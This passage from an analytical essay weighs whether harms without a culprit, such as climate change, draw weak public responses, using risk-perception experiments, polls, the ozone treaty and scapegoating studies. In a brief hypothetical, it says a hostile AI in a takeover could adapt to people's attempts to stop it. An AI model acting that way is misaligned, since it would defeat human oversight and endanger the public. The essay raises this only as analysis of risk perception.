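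| Electrical burns (lightning or fallen power line) | 15% | 69% | 60% |
| Lung cancer (genes or smoking) | 9% | 66% | 29% |

In eight of the ten pairs, more people found the artificial version scarier. Lightning was one of the exceptions, which counts against Gilbert's use of a lightning strike as an example of a threat that would leave people calm. People also did not always prefer the version they found less scary. Most thought lightning scarier than the power line, but when asked which burn they would rather suffer, 46 per cent chose lightning and 15 per cent the power line. More people preferred the natural version in all ten pairs, and some of this preference remained after Rudski and colleagues allowed for how scary, dangerous and bad each version seemed.

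Of the ten artificial causes, stabbing most plainly involves someone who means harm, but it did not stand out as it should have if intent greatly increased fear. The share of people who found the artificial cause scarier than its natural counterpart was larger for the car accident than for the stabbing, and the share who found it more outrageous was larger for the power plant accident. This is a rough test, because each artificial cause was compared with a different natural one, and the stabbing's counterpart, a dog bite, also involves an attacker. Across the ten pairs, how responsible people thought the perpetrator was correlated only weakly with which version they preferred (0.17). Outrage correlated more strongly with preference (0.42), but with so few pairs neither correlation was statistically significant.

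The percentages probably exaggerate how differently people react in ordinary life. Participants saw both causes side by side, which encourages people to look for a difference. They may also have imagined a worse injury from a car crash than from a hike, despite the instructions.

These experiments support the claim that people react more strongly to harm that humans cause, even by accident, but none of them systematically compares accidents with deliberate acts. Because humans cause climate change, this claim implies a stronger reaction to it, which is nearly the opposite of Gilbert's argument.

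### Attacks and accidents

William Burns and Slovic came closer to testing intent itself. They asked 121 business students about disasters at a theme park, according to *Risk Perception*, a presentation on research methods by Rosoff and John (2009). Each student read 16 scenarios. Some of the disasters were terrorist attacks, and the others were accidents or crimes, with or without negligence. The scenarios also varied in the cause of the damage (an explosion or an infectious disease), who the victims were, and the number of casualties (0, 15 or 495).

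*Predicting and modelling public response to a terrorist strike* (2010) reports that the students' perceptions and likely behaviour depended most on whether the event was terrorism and whether the cause was an explosion or a disease. Whether suicide or negligence was involved came next, followed by motive and the type of victim. With these factors accounted for, the number of casualties made little difference.

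Terrorism had a strong effect, but that effect can't be attributed to intent alone, because a criminal who blows something up also means to do it. In this experiment, the contrast between a criminal and an accident came under motive, which had less influence than terrorism. Motive also covered the contrast between terrorists who want prisoners released and terrorists who only want to spread fear, so its lower rank doesn't cleanly measure the effect of intent either. Still, the results suggest that intent is not the only reason people fear terrorism.

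Burns and Slovic (2008) used this survey in *The Diffusion of Fear* to help build a computer simulation of a city with a million adults. In each scenario, 500 people die in an anthrax attack, a bombing or an accidental propane tank explosion. The simulated residents go from calm to concerned to fearful as they follow the news and talk to one another, and community groups gradually reassure them. Both attacks cause considerably more fear than the accident. After two months, 44 per cent of residents are fearful in the anthrax scenario, 24 per cent in the bombing and 20 per cent in the accident.

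The simulation can't show that people fear attacks more than accidents, because Burns and Slovic put that assumption into it. They gave each event a "risk signal", a number for how strongly it points to further danger: 1 for anthrax, 0.8 for the bomb and 0.3 for the propane tank. They based these values on the survey and on conversations with emergency workers. The signal drives the investigation, which drives television coverage and then fear. Apart from available resources and delays, the investigation grows in proportion to

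0.10 × casualty impact + 0.85 × risk signal + 0.05 × fear impact.

The signal therefore contributes 0.68 for the bomb and about 0.26 for the propane tank, although equally many people die.

The simulation is more informative about what else might keep people afraid. The anthrax attack and the bombing are both deliberate, yet the share of residents who are fearful after two months differs by 20 percentage points between them, and by only 4 between the bombing and the accident. Burns and Slovic attribute the larger gap mostly to the length of the investigation, 60 days for the anthrax attack and 30 for the bombing. The speed of reassurance matters even more. If community groups take an average of five days to respond to the anthrax attack, 62 per cent of residents are fearful after two months, compared with 20 per cent if they take one day.

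Burns and Slovic note that their 44 per cent matches a national survey taken two months after 11 September, in which 21 per cent of people were very afraid and 23 per cent somewhat afraid, but they warn that the two figures may not measure fear in the same way. The survey also followed a different kind of attack, and a single match is weak support for a model with so many assumptions.

Other work finds that people assess attacks and other disasters in much the same way. Rosoff and John surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and found that perceived risk depended most on an event's potential for disaster, whether or not terrorists caused it. For both kinds of event, perceived risk was also more closely related to how likely people thought the event was than to how many deaths they expected. This seems to conflict with "probability neglect", the idea that after an attack people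 think about how terrible another would be and ignore how improbable it is. Burns endorses that idea in *The Path Well Taken* (Cato Unbound, 2009). Both could be true if frightened people also overestimate the odds.

People's reactions to an attack can vary a lot even when the attackers' intent stays the same. Rosoff and John describe an experiment in which 120 students read about terrorists setting off a radioactive bomb. The crowd stayed calm in some versions and panicked in others, and this difference explained 31 per cent of the variation in perceived personal risk that the other factors did not account for.

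### Reasons to fear an attacker more

The strong reaction to enemies that Gilbert describes is partly sensible. Slovic and Weber point out that floods and industrial accidents happen by chance, whereas terrorism involves "an intelligent and motivated opponent". They think terrorism should be analyzed with game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

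Suppose lightning strikes one of a town's two towers once a century on average, and is equally likely to hit either. If a lightning rod fully protects one tower, the town's risk falls by half. Now suppose a bomber attacks one of the towers once a century instead. If guards fully protect one tower, he can attack the other, and the town's risk may not fall at all. The history of damage is the same in both cases, but people can reasonably worry more about the bomber because he is harder to stop.

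An attack is also evidence about the future, since it shows that someone is willing and able to carry one out. Slovic and Weber give the example of someone who put cyanide in capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, killing seven people. The print media ran more than 125,000 stories, and the manufacturer, Johnson & Johnson, lost more than a billion dollars. Accidents can have this effect too, and Slovic and Weber cite Chernobyl and the chemical disaster at Bhopal. They argue that a train wreck that kills many people may cause little wider disturbance because people understand railways, while a small incident at a nuclear waste site or a genetics laboratory may cause a great deal if it seems to be a sign of something worse. By this reasoning, a minor accident with a poorly understood AI system could cause widespread alarm even without an attacker.

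Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic (2013), in *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, defend fearing an event that kills 100 people at once more than one that kills ten people a year for ten years, which researchers often call a bias. They simulated such cases and counted the years of life that the whole population lost, including those of children whom the victims would have had. In one set of simulations, a disaster killed half of one age group in a population of 160, either at once or over a decade. The population usually lost more years of life in the sudden disaster, particularly when it killed children or young adults. When it killed older people, the difference was smaller and sometimes reversed. In simulations of the United States population of 2010, the sudden disaster caused the greater loss whichever age group it struck.

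This defence is only partly convincing. Both disasters begin at the same time, so the victims of the slow one live several years longer on average and the population loses fewer years of life. But air pollution and diabetes, which Bodemer and colleagues give as examples of slow risks, have been killing people for a long time. If the slow disaster had begun five years before the sudden one, much of the difference would disappear. The argument about timing also has no bearing on intent, since an earthquake and a bomb that kill the same people on the same day do the same damage to the population.

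A reasonable fear can also lead people to do something dangerous. After the 11 September attacks, many Americans drove instead of flying, and Bodemer and colleagues cite research that found this increased fatal highway crashes.

### Where climate change and AI would fall

The two explanations give different predictions for climate change and for AI. In the table, "stronger" means that the danger should cause more fear than an equally harmful one without the feature.

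| Danger | If human cause increases fear | If intent increases fear |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change, for people who think it is natural | No stronger | No stronger |
| Climate change, for people who think humans cause it | Stronger | No stronger |
| Diffuse AI risk | Stronger | No stronger |
| AI takeover | Stronger | Stronger |

The evidence that human cause matters is better, although its effect on willingness to pay was small. If human cause matters, diffuse AI risk should cause more alarm than climate change. AI is plainly man-made, but climate change harms people through heat waves, floods and storms, which look natural even to someone who accepts that emissions make them worse. Rudski and colleagues' survey included a heat wave that killed 30 elderly people as a natural hazard, and only 9 per cent of participants found it scarier than carbon monoxide. Climate change may therefore cause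 less alarm partly because its effects look like ordinary bad weather. That would help explain the weak response without appealing to intent, and it would give no reason to expect the same response to AI.

Slovic's two scales do not predict a weak response to either danger. Climate change is global, hard to reduce and dangerous to future generations, and much of its harm is delayed. Diffuse AI risk shares several of these traits and is newer. Lacking a culprit does not directly lower a hazard's score on any of these traits. However, dread is itself one of the fifteen ratings, so a description of a hazard is not enough to work out how much it frightens people. A higher death toll may not add much fear either. Bodemer and colleagues cite earlier work in which fear peaked for risks that kill around 100 people and did not increase for larger groups. Siegrist and Sütterlin's comparison of nuclear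 and solar power suggests that people who like using AI may take the same evidence of danger less seriously than people who already distrust it.

The argument that it is reasonable to fear an attacker more applies to AI takeover but not to climate change, because a hostile AI system could adapt to people's attempts to stop it, while the sea does not adapt to a sea wall. The argument partly applies to diffuse AI risk. No one intends the damage, but companies competing under a new rule have good reason to look for gaps in it, so a safeguard might move the harm elsewhere.

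## Whether the missing culprit explains the response to climate change

Premise 3 holds that the lack of perceived intent explains, at least in good part, why whole countries have responded weakly to climate change. Most people now say they worry about the climate and support policies to protect it, so some parts of the response are no longer weak. But people rarely put the climate ahead of other problems.

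### Widespread worry, low priority

When Markowitz and Shariff published their review in 2012, American concern had recently been close to its lowest point. They cited a finding that 26 per cent of Americans called global warming a top priority in 2011. By January 2021, 38 per cent wanted the government to make it a top priority, but it still ranked 15th of 19 issues, Axios (2021) reported. The share of Americans who worried about global warming a great deal was 25 per cent in 2011. By March 2026 it had risen to 44 per cent, two points below the record, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

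Other recent polls give very different impressions depending on the question. Most of the figures below come from *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), an April 2026 survey by the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University. The two figures about voting come from an earlier round of that survey. The figure for "a very big problem" comes from *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* (Gracia and Shepard, 2026), a Pew Research Center report on a survey of 5,103 adults.

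| Question about climate change or global warming | Share | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Are you at least somewhat worried about it? | 66% | Adults |
| Is it a very big problem for the country? | 39% | Adults |
| Do you discuss it with family and friends at least occasionally? | 31% | Adults |
| Should it be a high or very high priority for the president and Congress? | 49% | Registered voters |
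| Will it be very important to your vote for Congress? | 35% | Registered voters |
| Have you urged an official to act on it in the past year? | 10% | Registered voters |
| Is it your most important voting issue? | 1% | Registered voters |

The 1 per cent figure understates how much voters care about climate change, because each voter could name only one issue. When Rasmussen Reports' *Midterms 2026* (2026) asked a similar question, 48 per cent of likely voters chose the economy and 2 per cent chose climate change, but even national security got only 9 per cent.

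Gracia and Shepard's survey allows a fairer comparison, because people could call as many problems "very big" as they liked. Climate change came ninth of 13. International terrorism, which has the kind of enemy that Gilbert thinks people respond to, was almost level at 38 per cent, and domestic terrorism was at 36 per cent. A large attack could quickly change that ranking, but in a year without one, terrorism does not seem to worry Americans more than climate change does. Inflation (66 per cent) and the cost of health care (73 per cent) ranked far higher than either, although hardly anyone thinks that somebody causes inflation on purpose. Voters may still blame someone for high prices. In the Yale and George Mason survey, 42 per cent held President Trump and his administration most responsible for a recent rise in the price of petrol.

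People can also stay worried about climate change while ranking it lower among the country's problems. The share of Americans who named it among the country's three most serious issues fell from 26.4 per cent in 2024 to 14.5 per cent in 2026, according to the advocacy group Research!America. Over the same period, the share who told Gallup they worried a great deal about it never fell below 40 per cent. Research!America seems to have changed its list of answers, which may explain part of the drop. But attention has certainly declined. At the peak in the early 2020s, 57 per cent of Americans came across the subject in the media at least once a month, and by 2026 that share had fallen to 39 per cent.

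Campaigners disagree about what these figures mean for politicians. The Environmental Voter Project's *Midterm Battleground State Poll* (2026) reports that 59 per cent of likely voters in eight states wanted politicians to talk more about climate change and pollution, while only 17 per cent wanted less. Responding to a similar report, Deiseroth argues in *I know a misleading climate poll when I see one* (2026) that general climate messages always test well but seldom win votes, because the issue is not salient. Both can be right, since a voter may want to hear more about climate change but still vote on the price of food.

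Support for climate policy is broad when survey questions don't include a price. Among registered voters in the Yale and George Mason survey, 77 per cent wanted the government to regulate carbon dioxide as a pollutant, including 56 per cent of conservative Republicans. Sixty-five per cent of voters wanted the whole economy to run on clean energy by 2050, but only 31 per cent of conservative Republicans agreed.

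Support is broad worldwide too. *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews from 2021 and 2022 with almost 130,000 people in 125 countries. Eighty-nine per cent wanted their government to do more, and 69 per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming.

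An explanation of the weak response therefore has to account for people who are worried and approve of action but do little to bring it about. In the United States, it also has to account for a very wide gap between the parties, which the missing culprit explains poorly. Climate change is equally unintended for Republicans and Democrats, and that didn't change between 2011 and 2026. A constant factor could keep alarm low everywhere, but it can't explain why alarm rose, or why it rose among Democrats and fell among Republicans.

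One could reply that the parties perceive the culprit differently. Many people evidently do hold someone responsible, since fifty-nine per cent of registered voters would make fossil fuel companies pay for some of the damage that global warming does to local communities. But a single poll cannot show whether those people are more alarmed because they see a culprit, or looked harder for someone to blame because they were already alarmed.

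### A danger that people mostly read about

Gilbert also suggested that people are slow to react to dangers that are distant or build up gradually. Elke Weber developed this explanation in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006). People can learn about a risk from a description, such as a table of probabilities, or from living through it. Weber argues that the gut feeling of worry that makes people act comes from experience, and that most people in rich countries know climate change mainly from descriptions.

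Experience is also misleading about rare events. Suppose that a town has a 2 per cent chance of a serious flood each year. The chance that someone who has lived there for 20 years has never seen one is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

If warming doubles the yearly risk to 4 per cent, the chance of going 20 years without a flood falls only to 0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.44. Nearly half the long-standing residents would have no personal reason to think anything had changed. Those who had just been flooded might overestimate the risk for a while.

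Gallup polls provide some evidence that experiencing unusual warmth makes people worry more about climate change. In 2012, 2016 and 2017, large majorities of Americans said that the winter had been unusually warm, and each time the share who worried a great deal about climate change was at least five percentage points higher than the year before. But this is only three winters, and the presidential election just before the last one could also have affected the 2017 result.

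Experiments that try to make climate change feel closer have been disappointing. Rode and Ditto, in *Can the partisan divide in climate change attitudes be bridged?*, review studies in which some people read about effects nearby or soon, and others about effects far away or much later. Most found little difference between the groups in belief, perceived risk or support for policy, and in a few the distant version caused more concern. Conservatives were a partial exception, and television advertisements about local effects raised concern in one conservative region.

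These results count against the idea that a better description would solve the problem, but they barely weaken Weber's explanation, because someone who reads a paragraph about a local flood is still learning from a description. It is harder for Weber to explain why the issue ranks low when 46 per cent of Americans say they have personally experienced the effects of global warming. They may mean a hot summer rather than a ruined house, but people still seem able to feel a danger and give priority to something else.

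### Who pays and who benefits

Economists have an explanation that doesn't depend on a psychological bias. If avoiding a tonne of emissions costs a country $40 and prevents $100 of damage worldwide, including $15 in that country, the world gains $60 but the country loses $25. Each country therefore does best by free-riding, which means letting others cut emissions without doing so itself. A single household gets almost no benefit from its own sacrifice.

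This explanation fits the combination of high worry and low priority better than the missing culprit does. A person who understands the danger can still decline to pay for a benefit that goes almost entirely to others. The explanation also fits people's views about who should act. In the Yale and George Mason survey, 66 per cent of registered voters said corporations should do more about global warming, but only 42 per cent said they should do more themselves. Rode and Ditto describe a study in which support for clean energy rose when people learned of its benefits, but rose less when they also learned of its costs. In other research, people preferred a charge on carbon when it was called a "carbon offset" rather than a "carbon tax".

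In the survey by Andre and colleagues, though, 69 per cent of people said they would give up 1 per cent of their income, far more than we should expect if people were simply selfish. This is probably partly because it is easy to promise money to an interviewer. But respondents also thought, on average, that only 43 per cent of their compatriots would be willing to contribute, which suggests another reason why generous people may hold back. People who will pay if others do, but who underestimate how many others would, can do as little as people who don't care.

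Cost does not obviously explain why some people deny that the planet is warming, since they could accept the science and still refuse to pay. But some people may reject the problem because they dislike the proposed remedy. Rode and Ditto cite an experiment in which Republicans were less sceptical about climate change after reading about a free-market solution than after reading about government regulation.

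### Organised doubt and the party split

In 2001, before Gilbert wrote his article, 52 per cent of Republicans and 72 per cent of Democrats told Gallup that human activity was the main cause of rising temperatures. By 2026 the figures were 28 and 90 per cent, and the gap had grown from 20 points to 62. The share of Republicans who worry a great deal fell to 6 per cent, the lowest that Gallup has recorded.

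Democrats are also more likely than Republicans to see harm from climate change. In March 2026, 68 per cent of Democrats told the Pew Research Center (2026) that climate change was harming people in the United States a great deal or quite a bit. About a fifth of Republicans see such harm, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026). Republicans' views differ by age. Nearly half of those under 30 think the country is doing too little about climate change, compared with 21 per cent of those over 50.

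Many sociologists and historians trace the divide to a campaign to cast doubt on climate science. In 1989 oil, coal and car companies helped found the Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group that spent the next decade disputing the science and opposing limits on emissions. McCright, Charters and colleagues (2016), in *Examining the Effectiveness of Climate Change Frames*, describe an alliance of fossil fuel companies, conservative think tanks and a few dissenting scientists that set out to "manufacture" uncertainty. McCright and colleagues argue that the alliance was defending industrial capitalism against evidence that would justify more regulation, and that conservatives were receptive because they also wanted to defend industrial capitalism.

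McCright and colleagues tested whether a denial message changes people's minds. In early 2014 they gave 1,591 Americans one of ten invented news articles. All the articles mentioned calls to reduce emissions. Eight added about 300 words on why doing so would be good for the economy, national security, God's creation or public health. Half of the ten ended with a 142-word summary of the usual claims of people who deny human-caused climate change. Participants then rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 7.

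Two of the positive arguments improved people's views of the specific benefit each described. People who read about economic opportunities rated the effect of climate policy on the economy 1.16 points higher than the comparison group did, or 0.83 points higher if they also read the denial message. The corresponding gains for national security were 1.00 and 0.66 points. But the positive arguments hardly changed what people thought about climate change itself, except that the economic argument increased support for cutting emissions.

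The shorter denial message weakened belief in climate change, trust in the science, awareness of the consequences and support for cutting emissions, and it did so mainly among conservatives. McCright and colleagues estimate its effect on support for cutting emissions as

−0.76 + 0.12 × ideology,

where ideology runs from 1 (extremely conservative) to 7 (extremely liberal). That is a loss of 0.64 points for the most conservative participants and 0.28 for moderates. For the most liberal it comes to a gain of 0.08, which is effectively no change.

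The effects were modest, and McCright and colleagues measured them within minutes of participants reading one short text. The experiment can't show how much decades of such messages have changed public opinion. Participants had probably seen the same claims many times before, which could make the effect of one more reading smaller or, as McCright and colleagues suspect, larger. The experiment does show that doubt can reduce support for action even when the intent behind the harm stays the same.

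Party loyalty can divide people even without a dispute about science. Rode and Ditto give the example of the Green New Deal, a set of American climate proposals that conservatives and liberals both supported at first. Conservatives then turned against it, especially those who followed conservative media, while liberals came to like it more.

Party divisions also explain only part of the weak response to climate change. McCright and colleagues cite similar divides in Australia, Britain and other countries, but denial has been most organised in the United States. Many governments whose voters accept the science have also cut emissions slowly, and cost is a better explanation for their slowness.

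### Human nature or politics

Two writers argued over much the same question in 2018. Nathaniel Rich's *Losing Earth*, which filled an issue of the *New York Times Magazine*, is a history of 1979 to 1989, when American scientists and officials already understood the problem and came close to supporting a binding treaty. Rich argues that neither the oil industry nor the Republican Party is to blame for that decade's failure, because the industry had not yet begun its campaign in earnest and a number of Republicans wanted to act. He concludes that people cannot give up present comforts to spare future generations, however they organise themselves.

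Naomi Klein replied within days in *Capitalism Killed Our Climate Momentum, Not "Human Nature"*. She thinks the problem was terrible timing. Climate change reached the top of the political agenda in the late 1980s, just as governments were embracing deregulation, privatisation and free trade, which conflicted with the public investment and strict rules needed to address it. She argues that blaming humanity in general hides the particular people and ideas that stood in the way.

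Rich blames human nature, but his account gives little support to the claim about culprits. The weakness he describes is impatience, which fits Gilbert's point about distance in time, and people could be just as impatient about a danger that an enemy had planned. Klein comes closer to saying that there was a culprit all along and people failed to recognise it.

Neither explanation fits well with the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer. Governments agreed to it largely for the benefit of people who would live much later, which is hard to explain if Rich is right about human nature. Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher, the leaders most closely associated with the free-market politics Klein describes, both supported it.

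### The ozone hole

The ozone layer shields life on Earth from most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying this layer. Like global warming, the damage was an unintended side effect of ordinary consumption and was caused by invisible gases.

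Damage to the ozone layer had no enemy behind it, yet people reacted. Many Americans stopped buying spray cans in the mid-1970s, and the United States banned CFCs in most of them in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone above Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol committed countries to cutting production of CFCs. This suggests that the lack of an enemy isn't enough to prevent alarm and action.

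The sociologist Sheldon Ungar attributes the alarm over the ozone hole to images people already knew. In *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000), he argues that anyone who had seen a science fiction film or played a video game could easily grasp the idea of a protective shield with a hole that let in deadly rays. The danger seemed immediate, and it gave people a reason to think about sunscreen and their children's skin. The greenhouse effect evoked no similar image of danger, because a greenhouse is a pleasant place and a slightly warmer planet does not sound like an emergency.

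Ungar's explanation leaves some room for a weaker version of Gilbert's. Rays that break through a shield resemble an attack, even though no one is attacking. To provoke a response, a threat may therefore need something that seems to act, but not someone who intends harm. Images cannot fully explain the response to ozone loss, though, because Americans gave up spray cans a decade before anyone had heard of an ozone hole.

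In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares the Montreal Protocol on ozone with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that the United States signed but never ratified. He uses published estimates of each treaty's expected benefits and costs to the United States.

| Policy | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
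| Montreal Protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion | $170 |
| The same cuts in CFCs by the United States alone | $1,363 billion | $21 billion | $65 |
| Kyoto Protocol | $12 billion | $325 billion | $0.04 |

On these figures, the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if every other country had refused, so it had little reason to free-ride. Kyoto would have cost it a great deal for almost no return, partly because the treaty did not limit China's and India's emissions. Industry also followed its incentives. CFC manufacturers disputed the science for years, much as oil companies later did. But DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, endorsed international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell substitutes.

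The figures for Kyoto are disputable, because they depend on how economists value damage in the distant future and because clean energy has become far cheaper since Sunstein wrote. But his argument depends less on whether the estimates were right than on whether American leaders believed something like them, and the Senate's hostility to Kyoto suggests that many did.

Ungar and Sunstein answer different questions, so both could be right. Images may explain why the public cared, and costs may explain why governments agreed. Neither explanation depends on the missing culprit, which the two problems have in common. But the comparison covers only two cases and does not rule out that lacking a culprit has a small effect. People might have acted on CFCs even sooner if a hostile state had been releasing them. Blame was also easier to assign for the ozone hole, because a handful of chemical companies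 made most of the gases. The ozone case is therefore better evidence against Gilbert, who stresses intent, than against Markowitz and Shariff, who stress blame.

### A loss caused by people or by chance

Historical cases differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. *Attribution to anthropogenic causes helps prevent adverse events* (Diekert, Goeschl and König-Kersting, 2025) reports an experiment that isolated one, using a game that 3,031 people played online for money. In each of two rounds, players had a different partner, and both chose between a cautious and a greedy option. The cautious option paid $1. The greedy option paid $3 if the partner was cautious, but if both players were greedy, neither got anything. Both also got nothing if a computer drew a red ball from an urn in which 40 of the 100 balls were red.

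A greedy player who ended up with nothing could not tell whether people or chance had caused the loss. Only some players learned the cause before the second round. Knowing it did not help them plan, because they would have a new partner and a new draw, and everyone already knew the odds. Diekert and colleagues looked at the 614 players who had been greedy and lost.

| What the players learned about the loss | Share who switched to the cautious option |
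|---|---|
| The two players' choices caused it | 45% |
| Chance caused it | 24% |
| Both causes were present | 34% |
| Nothing | 32% |

People were nearly twice as likely to become cautious after a loss that they and their partner had caused as after a loss due to chance. This is stronger evidence than a rating of how bad a hazard seems, because people changed their behaviour with money at stake. The result is consistent with the finding that people react more strongly to man-made damage than to natural damage.

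The experiment does not test intent. A greedy player wants $3 and accepts the risk that both will lose, so nobody intends the loss in either the human case or the chance case. Testing intent would require a version in which players knew that some partners had aimed at the loss. The experiment does show that people will change their behaviour after an unintended harm, provided they know that people caused it. They may do so out of guilt or regret, since they helped to cause the loss themselves.

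Diekert and colleagues warn that the climate differs from their game. One person's restraint makes a real difference between two players but almost none among billions. Players also had no reason to doubt what they learned about the cause, whereas scientists can usually say only how much more likely warming has made a weather event. A heatwave like the one in China in July 2023 would have occurred about once in 250 years without human influence and now occurs about once in five. This kind of finding resembles the case in the game where both causes were present, and there players behaved much as if they had learned nothing. Attributing an event partly to nature may therefore change behaviour very little, and a campaign that exaggerates nature's part could remove even that small effect.

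### How much the missing culprit can explain

None of this evidence shows how much the missing culprit contributes to the weak response to climate change, though it may contribute something. Laboratory experiments show that intent affects blame and perceived damage, but no one has shown that these effects change how voters rank climate change among their concerns or what governments decide.

In Gracia and Shepard's survey, 63 per cent of Democrats and 14 per cent of Republicans called climate change a very big problem. By a rough calculation, if everyone answered as Democrats do, the issue would rise from ninth place to sixth, one point behind the federal deficit. Democrats are this concerned even though the danger is no more intended for them than for anyone else. The calculation does not explain the party gap, but it shows that a missing culprit need not keep a danger near the bottom of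 the list.

Which wrongdoers people worry about seems to depend on their party. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to name terrorism, violent crime and illegal immigration as very big problems, and all three involve people who break the law. But only 27 per cent of Republicans named gun violence, which also involves lawbreakers, compared with 68 per cent of Democrats. These figures count against the idea that Republicans are more sensitive to enemies in general, which someone might use to defend the missing-culprit explanation.

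The claim is most plausible as an account of moral feeling, which is how Markowitz and Shariff use it. When researchers at Yale and George Mason asked Americans what kind of issue global warming is, 69 per cent called it scientific and 60 per cent economic, but only 43 per cent called it moral. The lack of anyone to blame could well be part of the reason. If so, it has kept many people from feeling that climate change is morally wrong, but it has not kept two-thirds of Americans from worrying about it.

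## What people do when a harm has no culprit

When a harm has no culprit, people often supply one. They may see God's hand in a flood or blame an oil company for more than its share of the damage, and campaigners work hard to help them do so. The argument from climate change to AI assumes that a danger without a culprit stays without one, but if this habit is common, people may not believe for long that nobody is behind a harm. But blaming someone makes a political difference only if it leads people to support a remedy or act themselves, and experiments on whether it does have had conflicting results.

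### Seeing an agent behind suffering

The psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, in *Blaming God for Our Pain* (2010), argue that people understand a moral wrong as something one party does and another suffers. When people see suffering that no person caused, they look for another agent, and God is an obvious candidate. In one experiment, participants read about a family picnicking in a valley that floods. The flood either drowns the family or only ruins their lunch, and either a dam worker causes it or the story gives no human cause. Participants attributed the flood to God most when the family drowned and no human was responsible.

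Gray and Wegner also found stronger belief in God in American states where people suffer more from harms such as disease and violent crime, even after allowing for income and education. States differ in many other ways, so the experiment is better evidence. It also casts some doubt on Gilbert's lightning example, because some people would surely see a purpose in a bolt that brought down two airliners. But believing that God sent a flood may do little for climate policy, because it gives people no obvious reason to cut emissions.

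### Blaming oil companies

A human culprit is more useful to campaigners than an impersonal cause. *A Dual-Motive Model of Scapegoating* (Rothschild, Landau and colleagues, 2012) defines scapegoating as blaming someone excessively for a bad outcome that mostly had other causes. It proposes that people do this for two separate reasons: to feel less guilty about their own part in the harm, and to feel less helpless, since an enemy is easier to understand and oppose than an unexplained danger.

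In the first experiment, 114 people on a university campus in the American Midwest filled in questionnaires. One group read that everyday choices cause environmental damage, and rated how well statements such as "I drive my car when I could walk" described them. Another group read that the damage comes from "unknown sources", and rated how much control they had over things like tornadoes and drought. A third group answered neutral questions about their personalities. Everyone then rated their guilt, their ability to prevent things from getting worse, and how much oil companies deserved blame and punishment.

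| What people had read about | Guilt (0–13) | Sense of control (0–13) | Blame for oil companies (1–6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage from their own habits | 7.03 | 9.67 | 4.53 |
| Damage from unknown sources | 4.69 | 7.94 | 4.66 |
| Nothing about the environment | 5.31 | 10.16 | 3.94 |

People who read about unknown sources blamed the oil companies more than the third group did, though they felt no guiltier. Their lower sense of control statistically accounted for part of the difference in blame. This is close to what the argument rules out, since people blamed a culprit within minutes of reading about a danger that had no apparent one. But the questionnaire suggested oil companies, so the experiment does not show that people would have thought of a culprit unprompted. It also does not show that they blamed the companies too much, because oil companies do contribute to environmental damage.

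The third group had not been thinking about the environment, so the reminder of the damage alone might have raised blame in the other two. To rule this out, Rothschild and colleagues gave 61 students the same description of the effects of climate change and varied only the stated cause. Some students read that young Americans like themselves were mainly responsible, some that middle-aged Americans were, and some that scientists could not identify the cause. Before judging international corporations, each student wrote briefly about either being a good person, which should relieve guilt, or having complete control over something, which should relieve helplessness.

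| Explanation for climate change | Blame after writing about being good (1–6) | Blame after writing about control (1–6) |
|---|---|---|
| Young Americans | 2.90 | 4.15 |
| Unknown causes | 4.37 | 2.92 |
| Middle-aged Americans | 3.52 | 3.38 |

The pattern fits the theory closely. An unknown cause increased blame only among students who had not just reminded themselves that they controlled something. However, each of the six groups had only about ten students, and every student did one of the two exercises. Averaged over both exercises, blame was nearly the same for all three explanations, between 3.4 and 3.7. The experiment is therefore better evidence about why people look for scapegoats than about how often they find one when a harm is unexplained.

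Scientists also know what causes climate change. Harms with unknown causes might be a better model than climate change for harm that arises when many AI systems interact, if nobody can trace how it came about.

### Enemies and the sense of control

Three of the same psychologists, Sullivan, Landau and Rothschild, had already argued in *An Existential Function of Enemyship* (2010) that people exaggerate their enemies' influence to make up for a loss of control. On this view, one powerful enemy is less frightening than countless dangers that could strike at random.

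Pacific Standard's *The Comforting Notion of an All-Powerful Enemy* describes two of the four experiments. During the 2008 presidential campaign, some University of Kansas students considered how little control they had over things like disease and their job prospects, while others considered minor matters such as how much television they watched. The first group was more likely to believe that opponents of their preferred candidate were tampering with voting machines. In the other experiment, students read either that the government was coping well with the recession and crime was falling, or that the government was failing and crime was rising. They then chose whether a friend, an enemy or chance was the most likely cause of various imaginary events. Students who had read about a failing government more often blamed an enemy for the bad events.

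The experiment about the government is more relevant to policy. Sullivan told the magazine that when their personal control was threatened, people who saw society as orderly tended to put more faith in the government instead of blaming an enemy. A danger without a culprit could therefore increase support for public action where people trust their government and increase hostility where they don't.

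However, in six later online experiments, making people feel less in control did not increase their belief in conspiracy theories (Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt, 2020, *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?*). In the first, which analysed data from 272 people, those who had written about an event they could not control scored slightly lower on conspiracy belief (3.66 out of 7) than those who had written about last night's dinner (3.99), but the difference was not statistically significant. People who generally felt less in control of their lives did believe more in conspiracies, but the correlation was weak (−0.24) and may have another cause.

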